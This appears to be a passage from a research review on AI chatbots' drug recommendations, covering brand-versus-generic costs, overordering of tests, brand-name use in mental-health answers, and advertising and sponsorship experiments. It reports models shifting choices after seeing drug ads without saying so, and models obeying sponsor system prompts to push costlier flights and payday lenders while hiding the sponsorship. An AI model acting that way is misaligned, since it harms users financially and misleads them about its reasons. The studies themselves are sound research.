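The biggest difference between the simulation and a real bill is generic substitution. In the example of 1,000 atorvastatin prescriptions, the model's choices raised the cost from $18,306 to $538,245. If pharmacists replaced 95 per cent of the Lipitor prescriptions with a generic, as American law normally lets them, the bill would be about $28,600, which is 56 per cent more than the original cost rather than 29 times as much.

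Substitution by pharmacists may also distort the cost comparison, as it may distort the match rate between models and doctors. If the researchers' records show what pharmacies supplied, the original total already includes the savings from substitution but the models' total does not, so part of the $55.6 million would be due to substitution.

Insurers also make it harder to get an expensive drug that a chatbot recommends. An American insurer's formulary, the list of drugs it covers, may leave out a brand that has a generic equivalent, or the insurer may pay for the brand only after the doctor explains why the patient needs it. When an insurer rejects a claim for Lipitor, the patient usually gets atorvastatin, its generic equivalent, after a phone call and a delay.

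When an insurer does pay for a brand, the manufacturer may return part of the money as a rebate to the insurer or to the company that manages its drug benefits. These rebates do not appear on the pharmacy's invoice. They can be very large for old brands in Medicaid, because federal law requires a bigger rebate from a company that has raised a drug's price faster than inflation. Lipitor's price has nearly tripled since 2013, so a Medicaid programme that paid for it would get a good part of the price back, while an uninsured patient who paid cash would not.

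A model's recommendation affects spending only if someone follows it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* studied two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a model's comments. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, which suggests that professionals don't always ignore such advice. But a changed prescription can mean a different drug, a different dose or one drug fewer, so the result is weak evidence on whether an American doctor would copy a brand name from a chatbot.

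These obstacles multiply one another:

real extra cost = a × b × c × $55.6 million

Here *a* is the share of prescriptions in which the prescriber adopts the model's product, *b* is the share of those that the pharmacist and the insurer let through unchanged, and *c* is the share of the price difference that remains after rebates. The simulation in effect sets all three to 1. With invented values of 10, 5 and 60 per cent, the extra cost would fall from $55.6 million to about $167,000 (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.6 × $55.6 million). Real values would vary from drug to drug.

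A doctor who copies the brand and adds "dispense as written" pushes *b* close to 1, and a hospital that let software order the first product on a model's list would do the same for *a*. The $55.6 million is best understood as what it would cost to follow the models with no safeguards for one limited set of prescriptions.

The estimate also depends on American prices. Redacción Médica asked whether the study would apply in Spain, where a reference-price system limits what the health service pays for products with the same ingredient. Many Spanish brands have cut their prices to that limit, so a chatbot could favour brands just as strongly there and add little to the bill. In England, by contrast, Lipitor's list price is about 30 times that of the generic, and the pharmacist must normally supply what the doctor wrote on the prescription.

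### Tests and referrals

A model's advice can raise costs by recommending more care, as well as by favoring the more expensive version of a tablet. In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and colleagues found that models' plans for 200 patient visits cost 3.2 times as much as the treating physicians' plans.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that the researchers used notes from real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States, with the patients' identities removed. They gave each of 24 AI systems the information the patient had arrived with and compared the plan it wrote with the one the physician had recorded. They priced every test and referral at 2026 rates for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. TechTarget's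 *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) adds that the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection, and that the researchers used separate language models to extract the orders from each plan. It counts 20 general-purpose models, which would leave four built for medicine. The medical systems' plans were no more restrained than the others.

| Average per visit | Physicians | 20 general-purpose models |
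|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| Everything else priced, mainly referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

The estimated cost of the models' recommendations ranged from $209 to $599 a visit, and even the lowest was more than twice the cost of the physicians' recommendations. Tests and referrals contributed about equally to the gap.

Much of the excess cost of tests came from the 133 of 200 visits where the physician had ordered none. TechTarget reports that the models added tests at between 45 and 79 per cent of these visits, depending on the system, though Stanford Health Policy's less precise account could leave the impression that every system did so at all of them. The models usually added routine blood tests, such as a complete blood count, a cholesterol panel and a thyroid function test. The researchers compared this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order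 tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, although the models don't have that motive.

According to Stanford Health Policy, the models also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs as the physicians did. But the researchers appear to have priced only tests and referrals, so the $314 probably includes no drug costs and doesn't reflect any difference between brands and generics. The study therefore can't confirm the $55.6 million estimate. It does show that following a model's advice could be expensive even if the model always named the cheapest generic.

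Extra tests may be the larger cost. A pharmacist can offer a cheaper equivalent to a brand-name drug, but a laboratory generally runs whatever test the doctor orders. At an excess of $217 a visit, 256,000 visits would add up to $55.6 million, and American doctors see more patients than that in a single working day. This estimate also assumes that doctors would order everything the models suggested, which the researchers warned would be likely only if no clinician reviewed the plans.

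The comparison has several weaknesses. The physicians had examined the patients, while the models had only the notes, so only the physicians could decide against a test because a patient looked well. Some physicians may also have ordered tests without recording them in the note, which would make their care look cheaper than it was. Because the notes are public, some may have been in the models' training data, although that would probably have made the models' plans more like the physicians'. Medicare also usually pays less than private insurers do, so the dollar amounts would be higher for many patients.

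The physician's plan may not be the right one. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The study measured what the extra care would cost but not how it would affect patients, so it can't show how much of that care would be waste and how much would be useful caution.

Other research is more favourable to the models. An Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported in Hayadan's *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (2026), found that six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4 per cent of cases, mostly on questions where doctors also disagree. This need not contradict the *NEJM AI* result, because experts may not consider a routine blood count unnecessary even if the physician didn't order one. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start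 dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites research in which models outperformed physicians at choosing tests with cost in mind. It also cites an AI system that coordinated the steps of a diagnosis and was more accurate at lower cost.

The cost of the tests a model orders is, on its own, a poor guide to how well it chooses them. *MedAction* (2026), a paper on training models to order tests step by step before making a diagnosis, compared three models on 100 hard cases, using Medicare prices. The model with the lowest test costs ordered about $841 worth per case and got 46 per cent of the diagnoses right. OpenAI's o3-mini ordered $1,162 worth and got 62 per cent right, while the model the researchers had trained for the task ordered $1,011 worth and got 70 per cent right. The researchers called their cost estimates "directional" because real costs vary with the institution, country and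 insurance plan.

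## Which drug names models use in free answers

The $55.6 million estimate assumes that somebody asks a model for a particular product. A person with a health problem may well ask a broader question, such as whether any medicine would help. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to such questions about mental health and, as a side analysis, counted how often the answers used brand names.

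### How the researchers collected the answers

The team, mostly from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, wrote 19 cases. Seventeen described conditions such as depression, binge-eating disorder and first-episode schizophrenia. The other two, a recent bereavement and ordinary stress, were controls in which treatment was probably unnecessary. Each case had three versions: a clinician's terse notes, a relative's account in plain English, and a hurried, misspelled message from the patient.

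Every version ended with one of five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for me?" in the patient's version), and the others asked whether there were any medicines, therapies, procedures or apps that the model would recommend. None of them asked for a product, and a model could reasonably answer no. The researchers sent each prompt three times to 41 models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek:

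19 cases × 3 versions × 5 questions × 3 repeats × 41 models = 35,055 answers.

They then searched all the answers for three medicines and the best-known brand of each. These were the antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft), the antipsychotic aripiprazole (Abilify) and lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse), a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and binge-eating disorder. The search matched whole words and ignored context, so an answer that warned against Zoloft counted the same as one that recommended it. This probably makes little difference, because the models advised against only 8.8 per cent of all the treatments and resources they named.

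### Brand names for clinicians and for patients

A drug's brand share is the percentage of answers mentioning it that include its brand name, with or without the generic name. Both "Zoloft" and "sertraline (Zoloft)" therefore count. In the clinicians' version, 3,219 answers mentioned sertraline by either name. Of these, 529 gave both names and 3 gave only the brand name, so the brand share was 16.5 per cent.

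| Drug and reader | Answers naming it | Generic only | Both names | Brand only | Brand share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline, clinicians | 3,219 | 2,687 | 529 | 3 | 16.5% |
| Sertraline, patients | 1,349 | 873 | 447 | 29 | 35.3% |
| Aripiprazole, clinicians | 1,292 | 1,119 | 171 | 2 | 13.4% |
| Aripiprazole, patients | 341 | 216 | 121 | 4 | 36.7% |
| Lisdexamfetamine, clinicians | 832 | 274 | 493 | 65 | 67.1% |
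| Lisdexamfetamine, patients | 406 | 61 | 211 | 134 | 85.0% |

The brand share was higher for patients than for clinicians with all three drugs, and relatives got answers much like the patients'. But across all readers, models very rarely used the brand name alone for sertraline (49 of the 5,974 answers that mentioned the drug) or aripiprazole (8 of 2,051).

Lisdexamfetamine differed in that a fifth of the answers that named it (343 of 1,718) used only the brand name "Vyvanse". In answers for patients, the proportion was a third. The drug has had generic competition in the United States only since 2023, and its generic name is long and hard to spell. Either could be the reason, but three drugs are too few to tell.

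The brand share was higher for patients because models named drugs to them much less often, and the drop was mostly in answers that gave only the generic name. The higher share does not mean that patients saw brand names more often. Each group got 11,685 answers, and Zoloft appeared in 476 of the patients' and 532 of the clinicians'. Vyvanse and Abilify also appeared less often in answers to patients.

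It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from who was asking. The clinicians' version stated the diagnosis in all 17 condition cases, while the patients' version stated it in only seven, and the writing style also differed. The published counts pool the 41 models. If the models that named drugs to patients most often also used brand names most often, the brand-name share would rise even if each model used brand names at the same rate for patients and clinicians. A cleaner test would keep the diagnosis and style the same and change only "this patient" to "me".

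Flathers and colleagues say they can't tell whether the pattern comes from marketing or from models using more everyday language with lay people. Whatever the cause, they argue, the model becomes an "unwitting sales representative" for one manufacturer. That worry is fair for Vyvanse but seems too strong for Zoloft, because 94 per cent of the answers to patients that mentioned Zoloft also used the name sertraline.

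### Naming an ingredient and choosing a product

Most free answers about sertraline and aripiprazole contained no brand name, whereas in the simulated-patient study one product accounted for an average of 97.5 per cent of first choices. These results can both be true because the two studies set different tasks.

Suppose a model always writes "sertraline" when a depressed person asks about medicines, and always writes "Zoloft" when someone asks for a product containing sertraline. Its brand share in free answers would be zero, and its product concentration would be 100 per cent. These results are compatible, because the generic name is the ordinary word for a substance, and a brand name is a natural answer to a request for a product.

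In the free answers, where the models could choose the ingredient, the most frequently recommended medicine for a typical condition appeared in 60 per cent of answers, and 11 different medicines each appeared in at least 5 per cent. An answer could recommend several medicines, so the 60 per cent is not comparable with the 97.5 per cent. A model can recommend many different ingredients and still name the same product every time it recommends a given one.

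Direct evidence from consumer goods shows that the brand a model names can differ from the one it chooses. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models several versions of the same question about brands in 42 categories, from soft drinks to cloud computing. One version asked the model to name a brand. Another asked for a recommendation and then, in the same conversation, "Which one would you pick?" In 26 categories, the brand that models most often picked was not the one they most often named. For running shoes, they most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and for web browsers, they named Chrome but picked Firefox. When Parikh repeated the naming question, models gave their usual answer 89 per cent of the time, but when asked to pick, they chose that brand only 31 per cent of the time.

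The shift in Parikh's results was mostly away from the market leader, whereas the models in the drug study mostly listed well-known brands first. One possible reason is that running shoes differ in ways people argue about, while equivalent tablets give a model little reason to prefer a lesser-known one. Another is that the drug study asked for three products, which is closer to asking a model to name products than to pick one, even though the researchers counted the first product listed as the model's choice.

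Parikh's experiment suggests that the brand a model lists first may not be the one it would choose. When a model's list of recommendations included the brand it usually named, that brand came first in 60 per cent of lists, but the model went on to pick it only 37 per cent of the time. If models treat medicines the same way, asking "which of these three should I get?" would sometimes produce a different product from the one listed first. It is unclear whether they do, because none of the 26 categories in which Parikh found a shift was a medicine.

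The two drug studies also overlap very little. The simulated-patient study covered 123 disease-ingredient pairs, while the brand counts cover three psychiatric drugs with famous brands. Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was tested in both. Flathers and colleagues call their comparison exploratory and plan a fuller one. The free answers show that the 97.5 per cent figure can't be applied to ordinary health questions, but three drugs are too few to estimate a replacement.

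The researchers also sent single messages from American accounts, in American English, without the extra instructions or web search that a chatbot usually has. A British user of a commercial chatbot might therefore see different drug names.

### When a patient repeats the name

About 95 per cent of the answers to patients and relatives advised them to consult a professional. Those answers mentioned lisdexamfetamine for binge eating 265 times, and 191 of the mentions came with a reference to a prescriber. Patients may therefore go on to tell a doctor the drug name they read.

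Generic substitution makes the choice of name matter less in American pharmacies. American brand names can cause confusion in England, where Vyvanse is sold as Elvanse and Zoloft as Lustral. The generic names, lisdexamfetamine and sertraline, are the same in both countries.

The name also affects what a patient finds online. Someone who searches for "Vyvanse" is likely to see the manufacturer's website and the brand's price, and could conclude that the treatment is unaffordable. A search for "lisdexamfetamine" is more likely to show cheaper versions.

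A more serious risk is that a patient won't realise two names mean the same medicine. Someone who read about Zoloft and then receives a bottle marked "sertraline" may think the pharmacist made a mistake, or may take it along with pills from an old bottle of Zoloft. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who doesn't know that acetaminophen is the ingredient in Tylenol and asks a model why one is safer than the other.

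An answer that gives both names is probably the most useful kind for a patient, because it connects the name on the label with the name that friends and advertisements use. The brand share includes these answers, so a rise from 16.5 to 35.3 per cent may partly reflect better communication. The brand-only count is a better measure of the problem, and for sertraline it was 29 of 1,349 answers to patients, or about 2 per cent.

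Word counts can't measure how often any of this happens. Flathers and colleagues did not follow patients to see which name they remembered, what they searched for or what they asked a doctor to prescribe.

### Whether models know which names match

Models might favour brands because they can't reliably match brand names to their generics. Researchers have tested this ability since 2024, mostly on models that newer ones have now replaced.

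Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic drug names in questions from two medical exam collections. Doctors had checked the name pairs, so the correct answers stayed the same, but the models' scores fell by 1 to 10 per cent. The results of this test, called RABBITS, could suggest that the models did not recognise the substituted names.

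The researchers also found that the exam questions appeared in widely used training data, which is another possible explanation. A model that had partly memorised a question about acetaminophen would lose that advantage when the question said "Tylenol", even if it could match the two names. Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RABBITS, later cited it as showing that models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly.

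Cancer drugs, whose names are less familiar, gave a similar result in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly matched about 97 per cent of 2,516 brand names to their generics and about 95 per cent of 367 generic names to their brands. However, the older GPT-3.5 was more likely to associate brand names with effectiveness, with odds 1.43 times as high as for generic names. If it had linked the generic name with effectiveness half the time, it would have done so about 59 per cent of the time for the brand. It also tended to associate brands with having no side effects. But generic names scored higher on a separate measure of how positive the language was, so the model did not consistently prefer brands.

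Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the information they have about drug names. For 50 pairs of brand and generic names, they asked five models to write something that made sense only if the two names referred to different drugs, such as an explanation of why one was safer. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta complied 47 times. The larger Llama model did best, but it refused only 21 of the requests.

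The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, telling the models that they could refuse and reminding them to recall the facts about the drugs first. With these hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the two names meant the same medicine. The hints mostly changed how the models used facts they already had, so their earlier answers did not come from ignorance of the names. The smallest model may not have known the names, since it often refused without giving the right reason.

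A later test used a much longer list of brands. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation* describes a search tool for the FDA's drug labels, in which a language model picks out the drug name from a question in plain English. It succeeded with 2,037 of 2,141 American trade names, or 95 per cent. In 1,848 of those cases the model only had to spot the brand name and pass it on. In the other 189 it supplied an equivalent name, such as risedronate sodium for the osteoporosis drug Atelvia. The 95 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model can match brand names to their equivalents.

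The free answers from 2026 suggest that current models also connect brand and generic names. Zoloft and sertraline appeared together in 1,370 answers, and Vyvanse and lisdexamfetamine in 967. The word search did not check whether the answers linked the names correctly, but models probably would not mention both so often if they did not connect them.

An inability to match brand and generic names is therefore a poor explanation for the brand-name recommendations in the simulated-patient study. The models were given the ingredient, and "Lipitor" is a correct example of a product containing atorvastatin. They also shifted partly towards generics on request, which suggests that they had information about some.

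None of the matching tests covered prices or availability. A model that correctly matches Lipitor to atorvastatin may still lack other information, such as which companies sell the generic, that an 80 mg tablet costs a pharmacy six cents, or that a manufacturer has withdrawn a product.

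## Experiments that add advertisements or sponsorship

If models can already match brand names with generic names, their tendency to favour brands must have another cause, and advertising is an obvious candidate. The simulated-patient study did not test the effect of advertising. A direct test is to compare a model's answers with and without an advertisement. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran this test with drugs in 2026. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington had run a similar one with airline tickets a few months earlier.

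### A heart-failure patient, with and without the advertisement

The drug experiment appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026 as *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*. The first author was Mahmud Omar and the senior author was Girish Nadkarni, both of the Icahn School. Jeannot (2026) gives the most detailed account of the experiment in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* and reports that Harvard researchers also took part.

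The team gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, a model read about a patient and chose one of four drugs. The control version contained only the case, while the other version placed a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, immediately before it. The advertisement described the product but contained no request to recommend it. *Реклама лекарства перед вопросом сдвигала выбор препарата у 12 чат-ботов* (Хусаинов, 2026) confirms that the patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same, so the advertisement was the only difference.

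One of the cases was about heart failure, and one of the drugs was dapagliflozin, originally a diabetes medicine and now also a standard treatment for heart failure. Two of the models never chose dapagliflozin when they saw the case alone, but chose it every time when the advertisement for it came first. The patient's details were the same both times, so the advertisement must have caused the switch.

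A jump from 0 to 100 per cent may reflect only a small change inside the model, because even a weak preference can produce the same answer every time. Suppose a model gave a rival drug a 45 per cent chance and dapagliflozin 40 per cent. An advertisement that moved six points from the rival to dapagliflozin could switch every answer. Such near-ties are common in medicine, where several treatments often suit the same patient.

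The researchers found four complete reversals like this among the combinations of model and case. That is about 1 per cent of the total if all 12 models answered all 33 cases (396 combinations), and more if the main experiment used only some of the cases. The reversals are the most extreme results and are not typical.

### How far the advertisements moved the models

Across the experiment, the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6 per cent of answers with the advertisement and 35 per cent without it. Jeannot gives the difference as 12.7 percentage points, presumably calculated before rounding. About a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have gone to a competitor therefore went to the advertised drug (12.7 ÷ 65).

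A model picking at random from the four drugs would have named each one 25 per cent of the time. The models therefore slightly favoured the advertised drugs even before they saw an advertisement. This could be because those drugs suited the patients better, or because companies tend to advertise drugs that are already well known.

The average hides large differences between developers:

| Developer | Rise in choices of the advertised drug |
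|---|---|
| Google (three Gemini models) | more than 20 points each |
| OpenAI | 3 to 18 points, depending on the model |
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) | no clear effect |

If the 12 models were weighted equally, the three Gemini models accounted for at least about two-fifths of the overall shift. A user of one of the newer Claude models would have seen little or no change, while a Gemini user would have seen a much larger change than the average. The differences also show that a model can process an advertisement without being influenced by it.

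Shryock reports that the team analysed 258,559 answers, about 650 for each combination of model and case. That is enough to measure how one advertisement affects one model, but 33 cases are a small sample for predicting the effect of other advertisements. The team tested the model versions available in February 2026.

### Acceptable answers with a different favourite

The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for supplements without good evidence or for plainly inferior drugs. The answers stayed consistent with clinical guidelines. Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) said that models leaned towards advertised drugs "even when" several options were appropriate. The "even" is slightly misleading, because the researchers reported that the shift often occurred among appropriate options.

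This is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence very hard to notice. For example, in 100 answers about a patient for whom all four drugs are acceptable, 35 would name drug A without an advertisement and 48 would with one. The rest would name one of the other drugs. An examiner who marked each answer against the guidelines would give full marks both times. Only someone who compared the two sets of answers would see the difference, and a patient or doctor sees just one answer. The models' stated confidence also didn't change when the advertisement was present, so it wouldn't help anyone detect the influence.

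The researchers also had the models explain some of their choices in free text, and checked the explanations for the advertisement's arguments. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7 per cent of those arguments, against 19.4 per cent for answers that chose something else. Part of this gap would exist without any copying, because an advertisement for a heart-failure drug lists the reasons to take it, and a model that chose the drug on purely medical grounds would give many of the same reasons. It is fairer to compare answers that chose the drug after seeing the advertisement with answers that chose it without seeing one.

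Only 29.9 per cent of these free-text answers mentioned the advertisement, from 5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The overall figure combines models that ignored the advertisement, and so had little to disclose, with models that followed it but left it out of the explanation, which gave the reader a false idea of how they had reached their choice. Opus 4.6 mentioned the advertisement most often, although the advertisements didn't clearly affect it, so the rate of disclosure is a poor guide to the amount of influence.

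When every option is acceptable, the harm to a patient's health is probably slight, but the financial harm could be larger than in the simulated-patient study because the models were choosing between different drugs, not versions of one drug. If an advertisement leads a doctor to prescribe a drug still under patent instead of an older one, a pharmacist can't reverse that through generic substitution, which requires the same active ingredient. The researchers did not measure costs, prescriptions or health outcomes, so nobody yet knows how often this would happen.

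The experiment was also simpler than ordinary use, with one advertisement inserted directly into the question and one question per conversation. The team did not test chatbots built for medicine. Shryock reports that grants from the US National Institutes of Health helped pay for the study, but Jeannot reports that it had no funding. Neither mentions money from a drug company.

### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

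Besides having a model read advertisements, a company that runs a chatbot can tell it to favour sponsors in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families under such instructions in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*

They began with a list of seven situations in which a company's interests and a user's interests conflict. They based it on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and on American law against deceptive advertising. In these situations, a chatbot might:

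- recommend an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheap one;
- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product;
- describe the sponsor's product in more flattering terms;
- leave out the fact that it is sponsored;
- leave out one of its drawbacks, such as the price;
- advertise a service for a task that the model could do itself;
- recommend a sponsored service that would harm the user.

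Most of the tests involved booking a flight. The instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour certain airlines, which paid the booking site a commission. In the basic test, a user asked for a recommendation, and the model could suggest a sponsored flight or a cheaper one from another airline. According to a later replication, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, on similar schedules. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering) and user type (well off or poor). A rate from 100 trials has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

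Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives results for five of the newer models. The two middle columns cover only trials with reasoning switched on. Ranges show how results differed between poor and well-off users.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Suggested it to a user who had asked for another | Did not disclose the sponsorship when suggesting it | Recommended a payday lender |
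|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35 to 38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31 to 55% | 61 to 76% | up to 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 93 to 94% | 81 to 84% | about 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66 to 93% | 65 to 74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56 to 69% | 100% | 0 to 1% |

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The rate at which Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the sponsored flight unasked is 28 to 50 per cent in the text but 56 to 69 per cent in the table. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive flight to 27 per cent of poor users according to one passage, and to none according to another. The second figure fits the reported average of 37 per cent across the two groups, since the rate for well-off users was 74 per cent. The broad differences between models are large enough to hold despite such errors, but small differences are not worth interpreting.

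No model did best on everything. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often of the five and almost never recommended a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it never disclosed the sponsorship. Its successor, Opus 4.6, mentioned the drug advertisement more often than any other model in the *Lancet* experiment, including GPT-4.1. The two Claude models may behave differently, but the tasks also differed. Users can see a labelled advertisement inside a question but not a system prompt, whose contents models may treat as confidential.

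The researchers found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops. As in the drug experiment, the influence came from what the models selected and emphasised. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one about 95 per cent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

The payday-loan test had much worse results than any in the drug experiment. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote well-known payday lenders when that was necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders charge very high interest to people who can least afford it. All the models in the published comparison except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at least 60 per cent of the time. This does not show that models would recommend harmful drugs as readily, because the loan test used an instruction to promote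 while the drug test used only an advertisement, and developers may have trained their models more carefully on medical harm than on bad loans. But the safeguards that held against advertisements might not hold against an instruction from the company running the chatbot, and neither experiment tested that with drugs.

### Whose money the models took into account

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of well-off users and 48.6 per cent of poor ones. They could infer a user's wealth from the user's occupation and circumstances. In the simulated-patient study, by contrast, the first choice hardly depended on the patient. One likely reason is that the models in the flight experiment were given both prices, while those in the simulated-patient study had to supply the products themselves.

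To find out what the models were weighing, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the airline's commission and fitted a formula to the choices:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (c − s) ÷ w + γ × r × s)

Here *s* is the price of the sponsored flight, *c* the price of the cheaper one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A high α means the model favours the sponsor whatever the circumstances, a high β that it gives weight to the user's loss, and a high γ that it gives weight to the company's gain. Suppose the flights cost $1,350 and $600. The extra $750 is 15 per cent of the wealth of a user with $5,000 but less than 0.4 per cent for a user with $200,000. The commission is $13.50 at a rate of 1 per cent and $270 at 20 per cent.

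Most models leaned strongly towards the sponsor and took some account of the user's loss, but they responded much less consistently to the size of the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part with the older GPT-3.5 in *Just Ask for a Table* and found the same pattern. The rate of sponsored recommendations was 10 to 15 per cent when the user's wealth was $500 and about 90 per cent when it was $200,000. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent made almost no difference. The models apparently followed the suggestion to favour a sponsor without working out what doing so was worth.

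### How well the sponsorship result holds up

Maier and colleagues also repeated the basic flight test on 10 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models from the original study. Over 100 trials per model, the open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 17 to 81 per cent. The tendency is therefore not limited to one laboratory's set-up or to the models that Wu and colleagues chose.

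The size of the effect is less certain. In the replication, another language model read each answer and decided which flight it recommended. The open-weight models' rate was 47 per cent when OpenAI's GPT-4o did this, but 65 and 71 per cent when two other models classified the same answers. With a gap of 24 points, the rate shouldn't be quoted to the nearest percentage point. Picking one of four listed drugs leaves less room for this kind of disagreement.

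The two studies may also agree less closely than the replication suggests. Maier and colleagues estimated α at 0.81 for GPT-3.5, against 0.86 in the original study. They treated both values as inputs to σ, which gives probabilities of about 69 and 70 per cent. But the original values make more sense as probabilities, because the original table gives an α of 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning, which never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users, and σ(0) is 50 per cent. If so, the correct comparison is between 69 and 86 per cent. The two results are then in the same direction but not close.

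The replication's most alarming figure is that both OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. Most of those answers probably were promotions, but the evidence doesn't show that all were. The researchers counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against payday loans. They checked 30 answers and concluded that such errors affected fewer than 2 per cent, but 30 is too few to support that conclusion. Even if none of the 30 was an error, the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

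### Why an experiment can show a cause and an audit can't

The simulated-patient study was an audit, in which the researchers asked the models questions and recorded the answers. An audit can show which drugs a model tends to recommend, but not why. A brand such as Lipitor is original, familiar and heavily advertised, and collecting another 880,000 answers would not show which of these traits leads a model to recommend it.

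Medical researchers usually solve this problem with random assignment. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, so researchers decide by chance who gets it. In a large enough trial, the two groups will be similar in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the drug. Language models are easier to test because they can be given the same case in separate conversations, with no memory of the earlier ones. Omar and colleagues could therefore give the same model the same case many times, with and without the advertisement. Dapagliflozin was equally famous in both versions, so its fame can't explain the difference between them.

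Wu and colleagues also used chance to pick the sponsoring airlines for each trial. Suppose a model tends to recommend Emirates even without sponsorship. If Emirates were always the sponsor, the researchers might mistake this tendency for an effect of the sponsorship instruction. With random sponsors, Emirates is sponsored in some trials and is the cheaper alternative in others, so the tendency cancels out. A similar design for medicines would take two equally famous drugs and randomly choose which one to advertise.

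Both experiments leave some doubt about what caused the change. The published rates for flights are not differences from a control. Grok 4.1 Fast's 83 per cent is how often it recommended the expensive flight when the system prompt encouraged it to. Since the flights were otherwise similar, a model without that encouragement would presumably choose the cheaper one nearly every time, so most of the 83 per cent would be due to the instruction. The drug experiment had a proper control, but the advertisement combined the drug's name, some favourable facts about it and a label saying that a company had paid. A neutral encyclopaedia entry about dapagliflozin might have changed the models' recommendations just as much. If so, models would favour whatever they had just read about, which would still give an advantage to anyone able to buy advertising space.

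### Influence in the prompt and preference learned in training

A language model's answer depends on what it learned in training and on the prompt, which is all the text it has been given when it answers. What it learned in training stays the same for every user until the developer changes the model, while the prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. The two experiments changed the prompt. The simulated-patient study had no advertisement or sponsor in its prompts, so the preference for familiar brands must have come mainly from training, perhaps strengthened by the request to name products.

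It is easier to find out who is responsible for an advertisement in a prompt than for a preference learned in training. An advertisement has a buyer, a seller and a date, all of which an investigator could find with access to the company's records. It can also target one group of patients, and it can change overnight when a contract ends. A learned preference may have no buyer, because it could come from millions of articles, package leaflets and forum posts that used "Lipitor" because that was what people commonly called the drug.

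It also affects how easily a user can remove the influence. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list the flights in a neutral table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1 per cent in the open-weight models and from 53 per cent to zero in the two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but the instruction to choose the cheapest flight probably caused most of the drop, because a similar instruction without a table brought the open-weight models down to 2.4 per cent. In the simulated-patient study, asking for cheaper or generic products shifted the answers only partly. This fits the idea that a learned preference is harder to override, but doesn't prove it, because the two tasks also differed in the information available. The flight models had the prices in the prompt, and a drug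 model without information on which product is cheapest can't follow an instruction to choose it.

Both experiments show that promotion in a prompt can change a model's choice. They do not show that paid influence caused the brand preference found in the simulated-patient study, whose prompts contained no promotion. Marketing could still have contributed to that preference indirectly, through its effect on the training text. Testing this would require changing the training text, for example by training two models on collections that differ only in how much drug marketing they contain.

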